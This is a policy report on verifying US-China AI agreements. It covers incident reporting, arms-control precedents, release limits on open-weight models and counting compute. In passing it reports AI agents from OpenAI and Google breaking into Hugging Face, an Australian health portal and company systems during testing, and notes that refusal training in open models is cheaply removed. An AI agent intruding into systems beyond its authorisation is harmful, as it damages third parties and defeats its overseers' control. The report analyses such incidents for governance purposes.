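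A law requiring companies to report within 72 hours would have cut the middle stage from 29 days to three. The prime minister's office would still have waited up to 66 days, down from 92, because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything. Better monitoring inside the company would have helped more than a faster hotline. A staffed contact point in Canberra could have saved most of the last nine days.

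Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government had not detected the breach. In OpenAI's favour, the company found it by reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident, and disclosed it to a government that might otherwise never have known.

Australia is an American ally, and Albanese later described the hack as minor. China might not react so calmly to a similar one. The news broke on the second day of Xi's September visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that the hack raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts that no politician had ordered.

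Other developers have had similar accidents. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during tests in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. The four large developers known to have admitted such intrusions this year are all American. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents because their agents are less capable, or they may have had accidents that they didn't notice or disclose.

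### How inspectors got into private chemical plants

Governments have brought a private industry under arms control before. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but it also had to cover thousands of commercial plants because many of the ingredients go into plastics, inks and pesticides. The United States and China both ratified it in April 1997, so both have long accepted international inspectors at private factories.

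Under this system, companies tell their own government each year about the relevant chemicals they make or use above certain amounts. The government passes these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW then selects some of the larger plants for routine inspections, which don't require any suspicion of wrongdoing.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration threshold | Minimum notice of inspection | Normal maximum length |
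|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 tonne a year for this chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes in total | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Inspectors look at equipment and records, and sometimes take samples, to check that the plant matches its declaration and isn't making banned chemicals. They don't need to learn how the company makes its products. A plant can cover sensitive equipment or agree on which rooms inspectors enter, an arrangement called managed access. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty. If an inspector leaks a trade secret, an American company can sue the US government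 for damages.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* that the Constitution generally requires safety inspectors to get a warrant before entering a business whose owner refuses to let them in. Congress applied the same principle to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It must show that officials chose the plant by neutral rules, but it does not need evidence of wrongdoing.

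The treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The US Senate insisted on a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, when a site's owner refuses entry. The US government could therefore be unable to admit inspectors it had promised to admit. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, so nobody has tested the warrant requirement. An AI agreement that allowed surprise inspections of companies would face the same problem.

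The United States took time to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its companies, even with the industry's support. The American chemical industry had helped negotiators work out the inspection rules and had lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. The treaty restricts trade with countries that don't join, and the industry's trade association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. But Congress did not pass the law needed to carry out the treaty until October 1998, and inspectors did not visit an American commercial plant until 2000.

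The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) shows that governments can subject private companies to declarations and inspections. Its failures have mostly involved governments, such as Syria's, which used chemical weapons after joining. The convention is weaker evidence that governments could cap AI training, because a cap would restrict an AI company's main product. Chemical companies had to declare their activities and admit inspectors, but they could go on selling nearly everything they already sold, since nerve agents have almost no commercial market.

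The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a better precedent for binding companies than nuclear arms control. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that the treaty restricted, and in 1988 it promised to stop producing them. The treaty also bound its competitors. But CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue and it expected to sell substitutes, whereas a company whose whole business is frontier AI has no substitute to sell.

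### Why the biological protocol failed

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 210 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, some of which would have been visited at random. Members could also have requested investigations of suspected violations.

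American drug companies objected to the routine visits because a visitor who took a swab could carry away a valuable secret, which might be the organism itself or the conditions in which it grows. Their trade association would accept investigations only in response to a specific suspicion. In response, negotiators gave the host country a great deal of control over what visitors could see.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would put business secrets and biodefence at risk without catching a determined cheat. The two complaints were connected, because each protection for secrets made the visits less likely to find anything. The companies' objections mattered but were probably not decisive. The administration also had its own military programmes to protect, and it doubted that any inspector could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory.

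| | Chemicals | Biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheat would need | Tonnes of material and a plant | A small culture, which multiplies | Thousands of chips to train a model, but only a hard drive to store one |
| What a company fears losing | Recipes and processes | Organisms and growing methods | Weights and training methods |
| Cost of complying | Forms and occasional visits | Visits and possible loss of secrets | The same, and the main product under a cap |
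| Attitude of leading companies | Helped to write the rules | American drug makers opposed routine visits | OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for some rules |

AI resembles chemistry until a model is trained, because training requires a large, conspicuous data centre. After that it resembles biology, because the trained model can be carried in a pocket. An agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) would therefore do best to concentrate on the data centres and the training runs inside them.

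### What binds AI developers today

The US government has fewer legal powers over AI companies' training runs than it had two years ago. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026 his administration introduced a review of frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily.

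Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September. They promised internal controls and outside auditors. Delo notes that the accord commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify regulators. No federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report break-ins and other incidents, but it has no regulatory power.

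States and foreign governments have filled some of the gap.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission has been able to impose fines on developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
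| Australian AI law | Government plans to introduce it in 2027 | Not yet set |

Illinois also has a law for frontier developers, SB 315. But state laws are an awkward basis for an international channel. California's reports go to its emergency services office, which may forward them to the federal government but doesn't have to. California's definition of an incident also depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably fell outside it.

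The European Union has the strongest powers. Its strictest rules apply to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, wherever the developer is based, so they can cover both Chinese and American companies. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. Rules that begin at release would have come too late for the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and for the Medicare agent, which was also internal.

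Australia's experience shows how slowly a government can act even after it has been harmed. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One of them says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty yet. The government also plans a regulator that could test models and impose large penalties. OpenAI faces no penalty for now because the agent broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

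Laws have little effect without people to apply them. Delo reports that the main American agency for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models last year, while British developers released one.

The US government can act quickly when it has a statute to rely on, as when the June export-control letter led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos. That suggests the main obstacle in Washington is the lack of a suitable law, and of political support for one, more than the companies' private ownership.

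### Can companies slow themselves down?

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to report them, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

There is a commercial reason to believe them. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of reputation by admitting a breach and 3 units if it is found out later. It gains by confessing only if the chance of being found out is above one third. In the Medicare case that chance was low, because the Australians had noticed nothing. If a legal penalty raises the loss from being found out to 6 units, the company gains by confessing whenever the chance is above one sixth. A law also keeps an honest company from looking worse than a competitor that hides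 its accidents. Australia is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which would also reduce the loss from confessing.

Slowing development would burden companies far more than reporting would. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

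The commitments so far cover the least demanding of Amodei's three steps, though it is still useful. An outside evaluator at OpenAI in June might have questioned the decision to let the test continue after the first alarm. But if evaluators may report only to the company, the US government will still have no information to share with China.

The companies have mixed motives for wanting coordination. Anthropic's executives seem to fear the technology, but a shared slowdown would also protect today's leading companies from smaller rivals trying to catch up. OpenAI has shown that it will stop some work after an accident. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model that had attacked Hugging Face. But that model was a prototype with no customers, and holding back a profitable product for months would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

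Even sincere companies could not simply agree to slow down, because American competition law forbids rivals to jointly limit output or delay products. Courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. There is good reason for the law, since competitors can also cooperate to hold safety technology back. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls.

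Companies can still lobby jointly for a law that slows all of them, and they can usually share information about accidents and security flaws if they leave out prices and release plans. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

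A coordinated American slowdown could be legal if the government organised it, but Trump has ruled out slowing down. An agreement among American companies would also not bind Chinese ones. Beijing could probably order its companies to slow down too, but Washington would want to check that they had done so.

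## Can limits hold once model weights are public?

A government can order a company to stop training a model or selling access to it. Once the company has published the weights, such an order has little effect, because people in other countries already have copies and can run them without the company's help. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, made this point in July in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, after reports that Beijing might restrict open releases. A limit on dangerous open-weight models therefore has to take effect before release. It also needs China's participation, since Chinese companies made nearly all the up-to-date open-weight models when Webster wrote.

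### What a company gives away with the weights

Nuclear know-how was less useful by itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb. Foreign scientists could read it, but they still needed reactors or enrichment plants. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone who helps another country build up a nuclear programme has to move fuel, centrifuges and specialists across borders, and intelligence agencies can notice these movements fairly easily.

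Training is the AI equivalent of the reactors and enrichment plants, and anyone who downloads a model's finished weights can skip it. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they take under an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit internet connection. Z.ai keeps its own copy, and everyone who downloads the weights can make more.

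Publishing a model's weights is different from publishing its code or the research behind it, although people often call models with public weights "open source". A paper describes a method, but another company still needs chips, data and engineers to repeat the work. Training code reduces some of the engineering needed, but not the compute. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that most leading Chinese companies publish their weights but keep their training data and training code private. Outsiders can therefore use and alter these models but would struggle to make their successors. A rule could also cover weights without restricting scientific papers, which the MIRI draft treaty does restrict.

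A company that publishes a model's weights also loses the safeguards that work only on its own servers. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains in the weights, but Klyman and Piliero describe it as easy and inexpensive to undo. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that refusals hardly got in its testers' way.

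Further training can also make a model more capable. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, all the improvement came from later training, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai wrote that this ability had developed faster than it expected. Another group with enough compute and skill could have attempted the same with GLM-5.2's public weights, so a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider what others might train it to do.

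### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, its researchers looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. They repeated the comparison many times with resampled benchmark scores, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the repetitions. That threshold is generous to open models. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months.

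The true gap may be larger still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers prepare more aggressively for the public ones, and that American companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the post cautions that private testers often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them less well than the developers would.

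AISI looked only at hacking. In July it published results for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such simulations and they have no active defenders.

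| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attack on a company network | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 |
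| Anthropic, as cited by Ferguson | Time for others to match Mythos | 6–18 months |

AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest that open models are catching up. But it warns against reading too much into them, because they don't cover biology or other dangers and don't predict whether open models will repeat the leap that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is at the long end of AISI's range.

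If a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model in January, and open models remain four to seven months behind, an open model with the same capability will come out between May and August unless developers in both countries hold it back. American restraint alone would not change those dates much, because the best open models come from China, and if only Chinese developers held back, American companies could still release such a model.

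Mythos was announced in April, so by the same arithmetic an open equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. Anthropic's estimate is October 2026 to October 2027. GLM-5.3, released in August, led the open models in Epoch AI's October comparison. If the lag of six to seven months is counted back from that release, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of early 2026, before Mythos. That favours Anthropic's later estimate, though one model is weak evidence. The lag will be harder to interpret from now on, because it measures what companies publish, and some Chinese companies have begun to hold models back.

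### How distillation shortens the lag

A company that wants to distil a rival's model sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its engineers don't need expensive trial and error to find out what a good answer looks like.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 showed how much this can save. DeepSeek trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights in two different ways. When the model practised on problems and learned from its own successes, it solved 47 percent of the questions in a difficult American school mathematics competition. It solved 73 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers written by the much larger R1, and this training used far less compute. DeepSeek was copying from its own model, which is legitimate, but Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing the same to American models without permission. In the statement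 Ferguson quotes, Anthropic says they "illicitly extract the innovations of American companies". It is unclear from outside how much of China's progress comes from this.

Distillation requires access to the better model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so Chinese companies had few chances to train on its answers, which may be one reason they are taking longer to match it. Once a model's weights are public, any company with a copy can generate as many answers as its chips allow, and no provider can cut it off by closing its account. One open release therefore helps every other developer catch up, including those in countries outside any agreement.

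### Why companies publish their weights

ChinaTalk describes Chinese companies as fast followers that gave up revenue to gain trust, brand recognition and users around the world. An American business may hesitate to send its data to a server in China, but it can run a Chinese model on its own machines. The customer then also supplies the chips, which helps Chinese companies that are short of them. *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* (Huang and Li) illustrates the trade-off between revenue and users with figures from the startup Vercel, where DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from 1 percent in April to 23 percent in June while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. Beijing encouraged companies to make this trade-off as a form of soft power.

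Meta had different reasons for publishing its Llama models. It earns its money from advertising and did not sell access to the models, so it lost little by giving them away. Mark Zuckerberg also did not want to depend on a rival's technology. OpenAI and Google publish weights too, but not those of their best models. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which it kept closed. Epoch AI's index puts gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150, a wider gap than the one between the best open and closed models this year. Nvidia, which sells the chips all these models run on, is working with developers to make open models more widely available, according to Shivam in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

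These motives weaken as a company nears the frontier and its best model becomes worth selling. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April, as available only through Meta's own service. This spring Alibaba kept its top model proprietary for the first time, apparently for business reasons. Commercial interest will therefore keep some dangerous models closed without any treaty, but not reliably, because there will usually be a company in third or fourth place that gains more from attention than from sales.

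### China's first restrictions

In July China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to Huang and Li's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were reportedly considering a stricter review before release that could delay a model or keep it from certain users. The officials worried that adversaries or criminals might use Chinese technology against China.

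Later that month Xi told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source", and he went on to call for security and controllability. Some listeners took the first remark as a promise to leave open models alone. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites the second and concludes that Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

Z.ai faced the choice a few weeks later. In mid-August it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Then it published them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. The delay gave Z.ai's security partners a chance to test the model and warn organisations about flaws, but it did nothing to prevent later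 misuse.

The government's own proposal came on 16 October. The Commerce Ministry and the Science Ministry want to add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export at all or may export only with a licence. In ChinaTalk's reading, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion weights;
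- it ranks among the world's top ten by ability, usage, safety or some other measure.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the rule a little more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. The draft would also ban exports of AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

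This is the closest either government has come to a release threshold, but the draft is less strict on open models than a reader would expect from its numbers. It excludes technology that is already public, and the ministry promises quick procedures for open-source exports, possibly including automatic licences. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. On 22 October an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The system might therefore end up recording open releases rather than preventing them. The public could comment until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the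 rules as a proposal on 3 December.

Companies have meanwhile become more careful. In November Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent removed some hacking ability from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Sceptics of China's concern about AI have asked to see restraint that involves a sacrifice, and these decisions come closer to that than any speech. They are still weak evidence of concern, because Alibaba can earn more from a closed model and all three companies knew what the ministry had proposed.

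### The case for leaving open models alone

A shortage of chips limits a government or company that wants thousands of copies of a model working around the clock, but it limits a small group much less. Opponents of restrictions can argue that weights are harmless without chips to run them on, and Ferguson, who wants to stop models like Mythos from spreading, concedes that Chinese hackers with an open copy would lack the computing power available to American models. But AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. A thousand attempts would therefore cost a gang $46,000 or about $1,200, respectively. Neither model was good enough to finish the attack, but a better one might not cost much more. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card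 caught up with the frontier within a year.

Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts his view with that of a critic, Papadatos, who thinks attackers adapt faster because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their methods in a week. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. That supports Papadatos's view, at least for software whose fixes are public before most people install them. Defenders gain most if they get a capable model before attackers do, and the lag between closed and open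 models gives them that chance only if developers let them use the closed ones.

If nobody may publish the weights of a strong model, a few companies and two governments decide who gets to use one. Anthropic chose more than 50 organisations for early access to Mythos, including Amazon, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and gave them $100 million in credits to look for flaws in their systems. A hospital in Lagos was unlikely to be among them. Ferguson thinks this arrangement threatened Anthropic's rivals as much as it protected the public, and he cites a critic who called it a club led by one company.

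For poorer countries, open models are also cheaper and more dependable. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with a closed Anthropic model and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Shivam writes that Indian businesses use Chinese models they can run and adapt themselves, and now face uncertainty about future ones. A business can keep using a model it has already downloaded, whereas customers of Anthropic's Fable lost access when the company withdrew it in June. Open models also help researchers, because some safety work, including part of AISI's, requires the weights.

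These arguments are strong against a ban on open models, but weaker against withholding only the few most dangerous ones. An Indian software company, for example, doesn't need a model that can break into a bank. The worry about concentrated power is the hardest to answer, because the withheld models are the ones that confer the most power. Governments could ease this worry by requiring companies to give hospitals, utilities and researchers in other countries supervised access to them, much as Scharre proposed.

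### A joint release threshold

Washington and Beijing could agree to bar their companies from publishing the weights of models above a set level of dangerous ability. Training, research and paid access would continue. This would be a small part of the nonproliferation regime Ferguson wants, and far less restrictive than the caps in the MIRI draft. Neither government has publicly proposed it.

The threshold would have to measure what a model can do, because size is a poor guide. GLM-5.3 alarmed its own developer, yet it has less than a sixth of the two trillion weights in China's draft. It was presumably below the compute line as well, since ChinaTalk reported in October that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations. The largest training runs in China used about 2 × 10²⁵. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a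 run of that size will match today's run of 10²⁶ after

ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years

The draft's top-ten test might have covered GLM-5.3, but whether a model is covered depends on which other models are in the ranking. The test could apply to a harmless model that many people use and miss a dangerous one in eleventh place.

A better threshold might be the ability to complete an attack like AISI's 32-step simulation without help in at least half of attempts. GLM-5.2 stalled at around the eleventh step. Testers would need to examine each model with its refusals weakened, since that is how a criminal would use it. They would also need to set the threshold low enough to account for improvements that outsiders make later. These tests have many flaws, so the two governments would sometimes misjudge a model.

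Someone would have to run the tests before release. CAISI and AISI have both examined Chinese models, but AISI planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 only after its weights became public. Companies in either country are unlikely to give unpublished weights to the other's government. The practical arrangement would be for each government to test its own companies' models by a shared method, perhaps with Britain checking that both apply it the same way. The US would have to extend its voluntary review of frontier models, which reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones.

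Publishing a model above the agreed limit would be unusually easy to detect. If a Chinese company did it, American officials could download the model and test it, and Chinese officials could do the same with American models. But by then the weights would be public, so detection could only deter the next violation. A threat to respond in kind would deter little, since the United States would gain nothing by publishing a dangerous model of its own. The penalty would have to be something else, such as losing access to chips or markets. Both sides would also have to guard their unpublished weights, because a theft or a secret gift to an ally would be much harder to detect than a public release.

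Each government would need the power to stop weights from being published. China would have it if the draft rules took effect and officials were willing to refuse licences. In the United States, export controls have traditionally excluded published information. A January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of the largest models exempted those already public, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule four months later. A company could also argue that the Constitution protects its right to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Weights, which people cannot read, might get less protection than code.

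France is the obvious third country to worry about, because Mistral, the leading European developer, publishes many of its weights. Mistral is far behind at present, and Ferguson found its best model in 114th place on one ranking in June. It could catch up faster by retraining open Chinese models or distilling closed ones, and if the United States and China stopped publishing their best models, it could win many of the users they gave up. France also has a history of staying out of agreements between the superpowers. It refused to sign either the 1963 test ban or the NPT, though it promised in 1968 to behave as if it had joined the NPT and eventually joined.

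Washington and Beijing would have some influence over Paris, since Mistral needs foreign chips. The European Commission can already restrict dangerous models under the AI Act, but it would have to act before Mistral published them. A company might try to escape the rule by moving abroad. China has recently shown that it can prevent this. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore, Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. Even if a third country eventually published an equivalent model, a delay of a year or two instead of four to seven months would give defenders much more time to repair their systems.

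Both governments have a selfish reason to agree. Terrorists and criminals can use an open model against the country that produced it, and neither power gains an advantage over the other from such attacks. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. When China's Commerce Ministry announced its draft, it cited the danger of attacks on infrastructure by "non-state actors". Bessent has already suggested the subject for the talks with Beijing.

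The burden would fall mostly on China, however. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, so they would give up almost nothing. Chinese companies would lose a way of winning foreign users, and Beijing would find it harder to keep its promises to developing countries. China may accept part of that burden anyway, since it is drafting export controls without any American concession. If it still wants something in return, the United States could offer supervised access to American models for defending Chinese hospitals and banks. That would fit the purpose of the deal and would not require Washington to sell China any chips.

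## What can be verified through chips and data centres

Models that a company trains in its own data centres and never releases are much harder to check than what it publishes. Most proposals for checking unreleased models rely on counting compute, because compute depends on chips and electricity, which outsiders can see or measure.

### Why inspectors would count compute

Training a model takes chips, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms fit on hard drives, which anyone can hide, but chips are harder to obtain in secret because so few companies can make them. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*, only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory that goes with TSMC's processors.

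*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no way to measure the harm an AI system might do as objectively as nuclear inspectors take physical measurements. Inspectors can measure compute, although it is only a rough guide to that harm.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a company did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that its known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden data centres. A cheat will evade the weakest check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it.

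How easy a training run is to find depends on its size. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.46 × 10²¹. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations then needs

5 × 10²⁶ / (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 145,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, about 140,000 chips draw 200 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 170,000 American homes. A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 2,900 chips and 4 MW, which would not be unusual for a factory or a large hospital.

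Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would cap training at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The same arithmetic gives the smallest violation that inspectors would have to find under each agreement.

| Training run (operations) | Chips, for 100 days | Power | Why this size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | Cap in the MIRI draft treaty |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | Cap in one other proposal |
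| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | One test for an export licence in China's draft rules |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW | The large run in the example |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | Cap in the remaining two proposals |

The strictest caps are therefore the hardest to verify. Inspectors could probably find a training run that broke a cap of 10²⁷ operations, but such a cap might allow models that are already dangerous. Z.ai presumably used less than a tenth of that much computation to train GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability alarmed the company.

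Each step in these proposals resembles something nuclear inspectors have done. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's methods one at a time.

| Step | Nuclear counterpart | What a country would disclose | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and count chips | New START data exchanges; IAEA accounts of nuclear material | Who owns its AI chips and where they are | Partly; there is no international register |
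| Locate large data centres | Satellites counting missile silos | Nothing | Yes, above about 10 MW |
| Confirm what the chips are doing | IAEA cameras and seals | Power readings, network records or chip logs | Only in small tests |
| Recompute samples of a training run | New START inspectors counting the warheads on one missile | Training data, code and saved weights, inside a secure facility | Not yet between rivals |
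| Look for undeclared sites | Intelligence, and IAEA visits to suspect sites | Access to staff and suspicious buildings | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |

### Declaring and counting chips

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers twice a year. They gave each missile an identifying number and notified each other of changes, sending more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, the hosts put covers over its warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covers. The inspectors could not look at every missile, but the hosts did not know in advance which one would be chosen.

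An AI agreement could work in much the same way. Companies would declare the serial number, owner and location of each chip, and inspectors would visit data centres to check a random sample against the list. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adds that countries that make chips should track each one from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret. The declarations would reveal where the data centres are, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests governments could accept this, since nearly all of them have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are. Washington and Moscow even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

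It is harder to check that the list is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for almost seven runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at the same time. To rule out even one such run, inspectors could miss no more than 0.7 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, and to rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations, no more than 0.014 percent.

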